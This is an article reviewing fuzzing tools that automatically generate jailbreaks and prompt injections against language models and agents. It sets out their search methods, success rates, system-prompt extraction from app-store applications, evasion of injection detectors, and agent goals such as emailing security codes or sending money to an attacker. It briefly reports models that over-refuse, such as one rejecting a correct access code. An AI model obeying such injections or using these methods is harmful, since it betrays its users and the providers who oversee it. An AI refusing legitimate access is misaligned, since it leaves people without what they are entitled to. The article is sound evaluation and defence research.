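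Inaccurate judges are still a problem for the whole field. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated evaluators had a false positive rate of 2.3%, close to the rate Yu and colleagues reported, but it missed 23.6% of jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges on 596 responses. The classifier from *HarmBench* found 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were harmless. The other three, all general-purpose language models, seldom flagged harmless responses but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

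The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), human labellers found almost no difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3 under the GCG attack, with success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. One automated judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama-2 look weaker, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama-3 look weaker. However, all the judges agreed that another attack was far more effective than GCG. By the same reasoning, the rise from 20% to 60% on Llama-2 is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Another judge could easily overturn the four-point advantage of MCTS-Explore over UCB.

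### Comparisons by other researchers

*A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested nine attacks on GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama-2 with 60 questions. GPTFUZZER was the most effective of the five methods that generate new prompts. On GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, it was among the best three of all nine attacks. On Llama-2, it did worse than fixed collections of templates, including the human-written templates it uses as seeds.

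This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found those templates nearly useless on Llama-2, but the two teams tested under different conditions. Xu and colleagues stopped each search after 75 steps, while in Yu and colleagues' experiment GPTFUZZER, starting from the same seeds, needed an average of 178 queries to solve a resistant question. Xu and colleagues also ran every prompt five times, so they made 385 attempts at each question with the human-written templates instead of 77. At least one attempt succeeded for 50 of the 60 questions. A fuzzer's advantage over a fixed list of templates depends heavily on how many attempts each is allowed.

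Xu and colleagues also tested the same templates on Llama-2 with four variations of the markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, and the share of successful prompts ranged from 2.8% to 13.9%. Two teams testing the same templates on the same model may therefore get very different results if their software formats the conversation differently.

*PAPILLON* (2024), which presents a later fuzzer, reports a new test of GPTFUZZER under a stricter judge. GPTFUZZER had a 90% success rate on Vicuna-7B, the highest of the five earlier attacks tested. On Llama-2-7B, none of the five exceeded 52%, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported that GPTFUZZER succeeded on 90 of their 100 hard questions. The stricter judge probably explains part of the gap, but the questions and query limits may also have differed. Researchers presenting a rival method also have little reason to tune the older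 one carefully.

### Limits, disclosure and release

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes errors, that the templates resemble their seeds, and that GPTFUZZER needs a great many queries, which may lead a provider to block the account. The number of queries matters more for attackers than for the companies that make the models, which can query them as often as they like. Yu and colleagues recommend the tool to developers and suggest using the templates it finds to train models to refuse better. They doubt that either blacklisting templates or training on known ones would be a complete defence, since both would miss templates that nobody has found yet.

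Before publication, the researchers reported their findings to the companies behind the commercial models. Their institution's ethics board said the study did not need its approval because it involved no human subjects. The researchers argued that publishing would add little harm, since public, human-written templates already worked so well. Those templates did work well on ChatGPT and Vicuna, but the researchers' own results showed that they mostly failed on Llama-2, where the new ones often succeeded.

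Yu and colleagues did not release the full set of new templates. Researchers could request them from a verified university email address, although the 2023 paper had printed one example that worked on four commercial models. The team made the program public from the start, along with the judge, seeds, questions and labelled responses, and they note on the code page that people can use it to generate their own templates. Withholding the templates therefore kept them from people who would only have copied and pasted, but anyone able to run the program could produce similar ones for about five cents per question, by the researchers' later estimate.

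## Later jailbreak fuzzers and newer models

GPTFUZZER needs human-written jailbreaks to start from, it takes hundreds of queries to break a model on a hard question, and its judge reports only success or failure. Later fuzzers address each of these weaknesses, mostly within the same fuzzing cycle.

### Starting without human-written jailbreaks

A search that starts from public jailbreaks may become less effective as providers train their models to refuse them. *Effective and Evasive Fuzz Testing-Driven Jailbreaking Attacks against LLMs* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes PAPILLON, which starts with an empty seed pool instead. A helper model writes short prompts to suit each question, which makes them less reusable than templates. The paper reports success rates of over 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% on GPT-4 and 74% on Gemini Pro. PAPILLON's judge first looks for harmful content with a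 RoBERTa classifier, then asks ChatGPT whether the response answers the question, which GPTFUZZER's judge cannot check.

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the target model's chat template instead of jailbreak text. The template is the layout of role tags, separators and standing text that software wraps around every conversation. Xu, Liu and colleagues had already shown, in 2024 tests on Llama-2, that it affects success rates. The fuzzer varies the template and leaves the forbidden question unchanged. It uses an adapted form of GPTFUZZER's tree search, but also scores each variant on ordinary exam questions, because a damaged template can make the model produce nonsense.

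Shen and colleagues compared three fuzzers on 12 open-weight models, giving each fuzzer 100 rounds and trying every new template on 520 questions. The averages for the two older fuzzers are calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

| Fuzzer | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| TemplateFuzz | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| GPTFUZZER | 69.2% | 89.1% |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 68.4% | 83.9% |

TurboFuzzLLM is a direct successor to GPTFUZZER that adds more mutation operators and a learned method of choosing among them, but on average it did slightly worse than GPTFUZZER in this comparison. It did better when the researchers attacked one question at a time on Llama-2-7B. With 100 queries per question, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 of 50 questions, compared with 15 for GPTFUZZER and 47 for TemplateFuzz.

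TemplateFuzz's scores on open-weight models involve a different kind of attacker from GPTFUZZER's, one who can edit the model's chat template. Such an attacker already controls the software that runs the model and has other ways to remove its safeguards. Customers cannot edit the templates of commercial models, so the researchers imitated the template changes inside the prompt. On five commercial models, this succeeded on 80% to 100% of questions.

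The judge is another reason for caution. It is a list of phrases that the researchers refined, partly by hand, until it agreed with GPTFUZZER's judge more than 90% of the time. GPTFUZZER's judge did poorly in *HarmBench*'s test, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the phrase list is accurate.

### Using fewer queries

In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) present TriageFuzz, a fuzzer designed to use few queries because providers limit usage. They found that a refusal usually depends on a small part of the prompt, and that different models tend to refuse the same prompts. An open-weight model on the tester's own computer can therefore help predict which parts of a prompt matter to a black-box target, so the fuzzer wastes fewer queries on ineffective changes.

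On Gemma-7B, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate with a budget of 18 queries per question, while the best competing method needed 62. With a budget of 25, it succeeded on 94% of questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 84% for GPT-4o and 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPTFUZZER's rates in the same test were 52%, 5% and 3%. A version of TriageFuzz that chose at random where to make changes improved more slowly, which suggests the predictions help.

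The test is hard for GPTFUZZER because 25 queries are too few to try even a third of its 77 original seeds. GPTFUZZER can also reuse the template from one long search on every question it works for, which lowers the average number of queries per question, whereas TriageFuzz starts a new search for each question. The comparison is most relevant to an attacker with one question and a closely watched account.

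### Feedback from inside the model

Almost every attempt fails on a well-defended model, and GPTFUZZER's judge scores every failure zero. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) looked for finer feedback in the target model's internal activity, much as software fuzzers use code coverage.

The researchers trained a small classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the activity of selected neurons. It produces a safety alarm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) before the model writes anything. To test whether the score could guide a search, they put harmful questions into jailbreak templates and sorted the resulting 4,000 prompts into ten groups by score. On the three models with enough successes to analyse, groups with lower scores had higher success rates, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. A search can therefore use the score to tell failed prompts that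 came close to working from those that did not.

The next table gives the share of questions for which each fuzzer found at least one jailbreak. LLM-Fuzzer is the 2024 version of GPTFUZZER.

| Target model | NeuronFuzz | LLM-Fuzzer | LLM-Fuzzer's responses per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 100% | 93% | 180 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97% | 215 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 184 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76% | 49% | 244 |
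| GPT-OSS-20B | 96% | 48% | 304 |

NeuronFuzz needed only one full response per success because it generates a response only to confirm the result. Its gains over LLM-Fuzzer were largest on the two most resistant models, which is consistent with uninformative failures having limited LLM-Fuzzer.

Ranking the failures explains only part of the gain. The researchers ran reduced versions of NeuronFuzz on GPT-OSS-20B. The version whose only feedback was success or failure solved 4% of questions. The version that used the alarm score but chose which words to change at random solved 21%. The full version, which also uses the score to choose the words, solved 99%. A search with yes-or-no feedback can do better than 4%, since LLM-Fuzzer relies on the same kind of feedback and solved 48%.

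NeuronFuzz needs the model's weights, so an outsider can run it only on open-weight models and hope that the templates transfer to other models. Templates developed on two open-weight models had an average top-5 ASR of 92.6% on eight others and 60.0% on six models accessed through commercial interfaces. Results on those six ranged from 98.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28.6% on Grok 4.5.

Xu and colleagues also propose using the alarm score to detect jailbreaks. Harmless requests usually score near 0 and undisguised harmful ones near 1. Successful jailbreaks often score in between, apparently because the template weakens the model's recognition of harm without removing it. A detector that flags intermediate scores caught 87.9% of successful jailbreaks on three open-weight models, with a false positive rate of 5%.

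That rate would be a burden in ordinary use, where jailbreaks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were successful jailbreaks, the detector would catch about 88 of them and flag about 5,000 other prompts. The researchers suggest using it as a first check before further verification, which is more suitable at these rates than blocking prompts outright. The test also appears to have used ordinary jailbreak templates, not ones that NeuronFuzz had optimised to lower this score, so the result may not apply to optimised ones.

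### GPTFUZZER on newer models

Luo and Han (2026) compared defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, so they had no attack of their own to promote, unlike the creators of the newer fuzzers. They ran GPTFUZZER on 100 harmful requests with 80 queries per request, a newer mutation model, and *HarmBench*'s classifier as the judge. As a baseline, they also sent each request 80 times without a template.

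| Target model | GPTFUZZER | Plain request, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 39% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 9% |

GPTFUZZER helped on both Llama models and GPT-4o but made almost no difference on GPT-3.5. On the weakest model, Vicuna, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, it did worse than simply repeating the request. Vicuna eventually answers most forbidden requests anyway, so a template can't help much. On Claude Sonnet 4, the template itself may trigger a refusal. Three well-known jailbreaks that assign the model a persona also succeeded on no more than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han attribute the poor results of such jailbreaks on newer models to training against fixed personas.

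Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, tested GPTFUZZER on 14 models with 342 questions. Its success rate was 28% on GPT-5, 18% on GPT-4.1, 50% on Grok-3, 4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPTFUZZER still matched the average of the 15 attacks tried on GPT-5, a model released two years after it.

Neither evaluation covers the most advanced models of late 2026. Luo and Han left the leading commercial models of the time out of their main tests, partly because pilot attacks on them had almost never succeeded. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 37 attacks, including GPTFUZZER, and found that fixed, single-message templates were increasingly ineffective on leading models. Attacks that adapt over several messages could still exceed a 90% success rate.

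A low success rate for GPTFUZZER is poor evidence that a model is safe. In Luo and Han's tests on Claude Sonnet 4, another template-based attack succeeded on 60% of requests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which used the same software and judge for all 30 attacks it ran, reports success rates on GPT-5.1 from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack.

### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

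Three of these studies attacked the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPTFUZZER or its 2024 version. The success rate was 18% in *TeleAI-Safety*, 79% in Luo and Han's tests and 97% in the NeuronFuzz comparison. Each study used a different set of questions, and their budgets and judges also varied.

The budget alone can account for a large gap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a paper that credited its own method with an 89% success rate on a Llama-2 model, against 31% for GCG. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each question, while GCG had one. If a model gives a forbidden answer only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such answer in 392 attempts is

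1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked Llama-2-7B 160 questions 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with the randomness of its responses turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack clearly needs to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

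The choice of questions also affects the success rate. Those 160 questions came from the earlier study, where they were labelled harmful, but some merely asked for tips on adult dating apps or how a paid website works. Of ten questions about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy. Answering such questions raises the success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong, which partly explains the 83% for plain repetition. *TeleAI-Safety* instead kept only questions that major models consistently refuse when asked directly, which makes a high score harder to reach.

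The choice of judge can matter even more. When Chen and colleagues applied 19 judges to GPTFUZZER's results on Vicuna-7B, the success rate ranged from 3% to 92%. GPTFUZZER's own judge gave 66% and *HarmBench*'s classifier 88%. *TeleAI-Safety* reports 72% for this attack in its main results, which is the average of all 19 judges, so its 28% for GPT-5 may also be an average over judges that disagree widely. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap for attacks that translate a request into a less common language. These attacks scored 96.0% when the judge looked for keywords and 2.7% when a language model assessed the answers.

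Using one judge throughout does not fully solve the problem, because it may make different mistakes on different models. If a model's true success rate is *α*, the rate that a study can expect to report is

reported rate = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

where *t* is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge detects and *f* is the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 50%. On the first, the judge has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16, and on the second it has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30. It is right about 80% of responses from both, yet the study would report 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. The same can happen between attacks, for instance if one tends to produce garbled responses that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the judge's accuracy separately for each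 model and attack.

Studies that name the same model may have tested it under different conditions. Meta originally recommended a safety system prompt for Llama-2 and later withdrew it, and Luo and Han ran the model without one. They also note that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account it has flagged for repeated violations, so a researcher who has already run many attacks may face stronger defenses than one who is just starting. Such differences may help explain why *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers.

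## PROMPTFUZZ: fuzzing applied to prompt injection

A fuzzer for prompt injection often doesn't need the error-prone judge that jailbreak fuzzers rely on. If the attack is meant to make an application reveal a password or print a certain phrase, a short program can search the output for it. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuzzer built around this kind of check. Jiahao Yu was also the lead author of GPTFUZZER, and PROMPTFUZZ uses the same five mutation operators and a similar tree search.

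### A bank account with a secret code

The seeds and test cases come from an online game that Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) built and describe in *Tensor Trust*. Each player owns an imaginary bank account, and a language model controls access to it. The owner picks an access code and writes a defence, which consists of one passage placed before a visitor's input and another placed after it. The defence instructs the model to say "access granted" to anyone who enters the code and to nobody else. Attackers see the model's replies but not the defence or the code, and they steal part of the balance if they get the model to say the phrase.

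Players do this in two ways. In message extraction, they get the model to reveal the code, then enter it themselves. In output hijacking, they make the model print the phrase without the code. These correspond to prompt leaking and goal hijacking in Perez and Ribeiro's tests on GPT-3. The game produced over 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences.

PROMPTFUZZ's judge searches each reply for the access code in extraction attacks and for the phrase in hijacking attacks. It needs no training and always gives the same result for the same reply. It can be wrong, for instance if the model spells the code backwards or quotes the phrase in a refusal. But a tester can find such mistakes by reading a few replies, without deciding what counts as harmful.

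A developer also needs the defence to let the account's owner in, which this check does not measure. A model that never output "access granted" would defeat every hijacking attack but also lock out the owner. Toyer and colleagues therefore also measure defence validity, the share of defences for which the correct code still works. In their tests, a small Llama-2 model once rejected a correct code with the explanation that it would be unethical to deny someone access because of their answer.

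### The preparation stage

Some human-written injections respond better to mutation than others, so PROMPTFUZZ ranks them before the main search. It applies each operator once to every seed and tries each variant on a set of practice defences. An attacker can't read the target application's defences, so the practice set contains similar ones that they already have. For each task, the experiments used 80 seeds and 50 practice defences, which makes 400 variants and 20,000 queries.

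In this invented example, the program applies three operators to three seeds and tries each variant on four practice defences. A tick marks a success and a cross marks a failure.

| | Expand | Shorten | Rephrase | Seed's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | ✓✓✗✓ | ✗✓✗✗ | ✓✓✗✗ | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Seed B | ✓✓✓✓ | ✗✗✗✗ | ✗✓✗✗ | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Seed C | ✗✓✗✗ | ✗✗✗✓ | ✗✗✗✗ | 2 of 12 (17%) |
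| Operator's success rate | 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | |

If the program has room for two seeds, it keeps A and B and drops C. Seed B produced the best single variant, but A ranks higher because its variants did better on average. The program uses the operators' rates as weights, so in the next stage it will choose expand four times as often as shorten. It also saves the most successful variants from each operator as examples.

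The ranking ignores a seed's own success rate, which makes sense because the fuzzer uses seeds only to generate new prompts. Yu and colleagues traced their best prompts back to the original seeds and found that some of those seeds had worked on very few defences. The ranking is noisy because each seed gets only one variant per operator and the mutation model's wording varies at random. To allow for this, the researchers kept 50 of the 80 seeds in their experiments.

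### The focus stage

The focus stage attacks the target defences and uses most of the budget. In each round, the program selects a seed by tree search, picks an operator according to the weights, and has GPT-3.5 Turbo apply it. GPTFUZZER gave its mutation model only a written instruction, but PROMPTFUZZ also includes the three saved variants most similar to the current seed, so that the model can imitate changes that have already worked.

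The program then tries the new variant on the target defences one at a time, and it abandons the variant if beating every remaining defence would still leave its success rate below half the best so far. For example, if there are 150 target defences and the best variant has beaten 90, a new variant must be able to beat at least 45, so the program abandons it after about 106 failures. An abandoned variant does not join the pool, even if it succeeded a few times, so the program should waste fewer rounds than GPTFUZZER on weak variants.

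The paper's prose gives a different rule, which would stop the program after 45 failures in this example. That rule would become more lenient as the best success rate rose, the opposite of the stated aim, so the pseudocode's version above is probably correct.

### Results on GPT-3.5

Yu and colleagues attacked 150 target defences per task on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They allowed up to 150,000 queries per task, which cost about $30, and ran the focus stage five times.

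They compared PROMPTFUZZ with its own seeds, five human-written prompts per task from other collections, and the white-box attack GCG, which they ran on four open-weight models. They also adapted GPTFUZZER to prompt injection, using Tensor Trust attacks as seeds, the string check as judge and the same query budget. In the table, top-1 and top-5 ASR are shares of the defences rather than of forbidden questions. Coverage is the share of defences that a method beat with at least one of its prompts.

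| Method | Extraction: top-1 | Extraction: top-5 | Extraction: coverage | Hijacking: top-1 | Hijacking: top-5 | Hijacking: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original seeds | 20.7% | 44.0% | 74.7% | 18.0% | 38.7% | 80.0% |
| Other human-written prompts | 6.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| GCG | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Adapted GPTFUZZER | 35.3% | 62.0% | 80.0% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 94.7% |
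| PROMPTFUZZ | 64.9% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 75.3% | 86.0% | 98.5% |

The comparison with GPTFUZZER is the most informative, because both programs started from human attacks in the same game and had the same budget. PROMPTFUZZ's best prompt beat nearly twice as many defences as GPTFUZZER's in extraction and over 40% more in hijacking. Repeated runs varied by only three or four points, so chance can't explain the gaps. Coverage is a poorer measure of a search because it rises with the number of prompts. The 80 seeds gave 80 attempts at each defence, while the other human-written prompts gave five.

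Toyer and colleagues built their benchmarks from pairs of an attack and a defence, and kept a pair only if the attack had worked on at least two of three models. Every defence in the benchmarks had therefore already failed against at least one human-written attack, so the coverage figures also don't show that PROMPTFUZZ could beat nearly any defence a person might write.

All 80 seeds failed against 38 of the extraction defences and 30 of the hijacking defences, and Yu and colleagues ran PROMPTFUZZ on these alone. In each task, the best prompt it found beat about a quarter of these defences. Together, its prompts beat 68% in extraction and 97% in hijacking. As with GPTFUZZER on Llama-2, the search could succeed when it started from failed attacks, but a single prompt that worked widely was much harder to find.

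### The effect of each component

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the top-1 ASR.

| Version | Extraction | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| Without seed ranking | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| Without early termination | 60.9% | 40.7% |
| Without examples for the mutation model | 61.3% | 57.3% |
| Without operator weights | 60.7% | 72.0% |
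| With examples chosen at random | 62.7% | 73.0% |

In extraction, no single component added more than six points, and some of the differences could be chance. In hijacking, the examples mattered, but seed ranking and early termination mattered far more. Removing either one made PROMPTFUZZ do worse than the adapted GPTFUZZER, which has neither. Yu and colleagues do not explain this. It may be because PROMPTFUZZ's tree search, as they describe it, lacks GPTFUZZER's penalty for long lines of descent. The search may therefore depend on the other components to avoid getting stuck in one family of prompts.

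Performance on hijacking levelled off after about 2,000 queries, and Yu and colleagues suggest stopping there to save money. Testing a variant takes up to 150 queries, so 2,000 queries cover only 13 to 20 variants. If the figure is right, most of the performance came from the preparation stage, which fits the large drop in performance when seed ranking was removed.

### The competition and live applications

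Yu and colleagues then entered the Tensor Trust game itself. They manually submitted the five best prompts for each task and wrote no new ones. Within two hours their account ranked 7th out of more than 4,000, and they had successfully attacked the players ranked 5th, 6th, 8th and 10th.

This test was against live opponents, but in the same game that had supplied the seeds and practice defences. The leaderboard ranks accounts by balance, and a successful attacker takes a fraction of the victim's money, so a few thefts from rich accounts can lift a newcomer past thousands of accounts with small balances. The account's attack success rate in the game was 14.1%, the second highest among the top ten players but far below the 65% and 75% that the best prompts had reached in the benchmark. Its attacks on the four richest players failed.

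The researchers also changed six extraction prompts to ask for the system prompt and tried them on 20 popular applications. The most successful prompt worked on nine of ten applications from OpenAI's store and four of ten from Coze, a similar store. The researchers had no copies of the real system prompts, so they couldn't use the string check and could have mistaken a convincing prompt made up by the model for a leak.

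### Similar tests on newer models

All the measured searches targeted GPT-3.5, but newer models also fail tests of this kind. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and had a language model develop attacks in rounds of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each revealed all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300 rounds, but it also revealed all three in a single reply.

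That study also uses a string search as the judge, but gives partial credit for each secret and for fragments of the system prompt, so near misses score higher than complete failures. The system prompt contained no security rules, so the results show how models behave by default. Each model also wrote the attacks on itself, so Claude may have resisted longer partly because its attacks were weaker. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company with a commercial interest in such testing.

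The attacker's strength affects these results. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that target models resisted less as the attacking model became stronger, and concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to resist injection

Since defence prompts had not stopped PROMPTFUZZ, Yu and colleagues tried changing the model itself. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means that they trained it further on a small set of examples. They imitated a method that OpenAI had used to teach models an instruction hierarchy, but had to make their own dataset because OpenAI had not released one. None of the 1,940 examples came from PROMPTFUZZ's search. They consisted of:

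- 393 human-written attacks from Tensor Trust, each with a reply that did not give in to it
- 361 synthetic cases in which the input tries to make the model break a rule or abandon its task
- 186 cases in which the user's request agrees with the system prompt, so the model should carry it out
- 1,000 ordinary instructions, to discourage the model from refusing too much

In one of the synthetic cases, the system prompt is an instruction to paraphrase the user's sentence, which is a command. The correct response is to paraphrase the command.

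After the training, the best original seed beat fewer than 5% of the defences in each task, down from about 20%. Yu and colleagues then ran PROMPTFUZZ on the fine-tuned model. For each task, it found a prompt that beat more than 10% of the defences, and its prompts together beat more than 40%. On the original model, the best prompts had beaten 65% and 75%, and the prompts together had beaten more than 90%.

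The training therefore made the model much more resistant, but a test with only the old attacks would have exaggerated the protection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, later found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks across 12 defences. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Yu and colleagues ran the new search only once to save money. The conditions also favoured the fine-tuned model, since the training and test prompts came from the same game, though none appeared in both. Yu and colleagues suggest adding the newly found prompts to the training data and repeating the cycle, but did not test this.

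To check whether fine-tuning had made the model worse at ordinary tasks, the researchers gave both models 1,531 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Accuracy fell from 65.05% before fine-tuning to 63.58% after, a difference of about 22 questions, which could be chance. They concluded that fine-tuning had not degraded the model.

An exam is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it doesn't test whether the model still does its job under a system prompt. In the Tensor Trust examples, the correct response was always one that resisted the attack, so the model could have learned to deny access to everyone, even people with the right code. Yu and colleagues do not report defence validity, which would have revealed this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model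 that was about 91% robust on Tensor Trust largely because it refused so readily.

Newer training of this kind shows that a model can become more resistant without refusing everyone, but also that it can get worse in ways an exam doesn't measure. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI reports that the model's score on a Tensor Trust test of over-refusal barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, and its score on a difficult science exam stayed the same. However, its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

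### Commercial detectors

Yu and colleagues also submitted prompts to two commercial services that detect injections, whose vendors they did not name. Both services flagged nearly all the prompts that PROMPTFUZZ had developed against the original GPT-3.5. They missed many of the prompts it had developed against the fine-tuned model, and one service missed most of them. The researchers suggest that the search produced less conspicuous attacks because the fine-tuned model was more resistant.

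They tested only 20 prompts from each group, and prompts from a single search may be closely related, so one unfamiliar trick could account for much of the difference. The prompts that escaped detection also came from the search with the lower success rates, so a service that missed them might still catch the most effective attacks. But one prompt evaded a vendor's service and made the service's own language model print "Access Granted", which shows that the prompt injection worked on the detector itself.

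## AgentVigil: fuzzing agents that read untrusted content

PROMPTFUZZ could test an injection by sending one query and searching the reply. An agent may need a dozen steps to finish one job, and an attack on it succeeds only if the agent takes an action, such as sending an email or paying a bill. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing to agents to find indirect injections.

### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

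Planted text has to get through every stage between the page and the agent's action to take effect. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested a web agent that used one model to describe images and another, GPT-4o, to choose actions. They altered a product image too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker's message appeared in 92% of the descriptions, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of cases. Adding a third model to review the agent's work lowered that rate to 25% when the reviewer was given a clean description. The rate rose to 36% when the reviewer was given the corrupted one, because it accepted more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones.

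An agent can also try to follow an injection and fail. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used a language model to judge from an agent's first response whether the agent would try to follow an attack. For an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the judge flagged every attack that worked, but only 52% of the attacks it flagged succeeded. Many of the others failed during execution.

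The attacker may learn very little from a failure. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the agent on similar tasks but sees only whether the attack worked, for instance by checking whether a stolen document has arrived in an inbox. An empty inbox doesn't show whether the agent never opened the planted email, recognised the attack, or obeyed it but got the address wrong. Most early attempts fail, so a fuzzer guided only by successes starts by searching almost at random. A given budget also buys fewer attempts, because each one is a complete run of the agent.

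### The two benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark used to test AgentVigil, simulates four workplaces and services with 74 tools in total. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Injected goals | Example of a user task | Example of an injected goal |
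|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 21 | 5 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill saved as a file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

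In the appointments task, the planted text might be in the description of a calendar event. After the agent finishes, a short program checks whether the simulated mailbox contains the email the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an effective injection might hijack the judge too. Their check gives no credit for partial success. One goal combined the Paris booking with emailing the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the attack's recorded success rate was 0%.

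Small details in the planted text also mattered. A handwritten injection that addressed the model and user in general terms succeeded in 45.8% of cases on GPT-4o. Using the correct names raised the success rate only to 47.7%, but a wrong name for either the user or the model cut it to about 23%.

The second benchmark is VWA-Adv, which Wu and colleagues built from 200 tasks on a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change only their own listing or post. In illusioning, the attacker tries to make the agent treat false information about an item, such as its colour or price, as true. In goal misdirection, the attacker tries to make the agent do something its user did not ask for, such as adding the item to the cart.

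Wu and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack, and started the agent on the page with the planted material. AgentDojo's injections are likewise in places that the user's task requires the agent to read. The success rates on both benchmarks therefore don't account for the chance that an agent in ordinary use would never see the injection.

### How AgentVigil searches

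AgentVigil follows the same cycle as GPTFUZZER but changes most of the components.

| Component | GPTFUZZER | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|
| Starting templates | 77 public jailbreaks | Injections from research, websites and the team's own ideas |
| Gaps to fill in | The forbidden question | The attacker's goal, the user's task and the model's name |
| Feedback | A trained judge reads the reply | The benchmark checks what the agent did |
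| Score | Share of questions that succeed | Share of cases that succeed, plus a bonus for new ones |
| Additions to the pool | Variants that succeed at least once | Every variant |
| Choice of seed | Level by level down a family tree | Highest-scoring template anywhere in the tree |
| Mutation | Five operators | The same five operators |

The bonus rewards a template for succeeding where all earlier ones failed:

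score = successes / cases tried + *C* × (new successes / cases tried)

The constant *C* sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose *C* is 1 and the program tries two templates on 40 cases. The first succeeds in 12, but earlier templates had already succeeded in those 12, so it scores 0.30. The second succeeds in eight, of which five are new, and scores 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.325. AgentVigil ranks the second higher, which steers the search towards a set of templates that together work on many different tasks. GPTFUZZER's reward doesn't depend on which questions other templates have already solved.

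Wang and colleagues present the bonus as intermediate feedback that makes up for how rarely templates succeed. But a template that fails in every case scores zero no matter how close it came, so the bonus helps only after a template has worked at least once. Their other remedies probably matter more at the start. The initial templates already work in some cases, and the program tries each variant on a sample of tasks.

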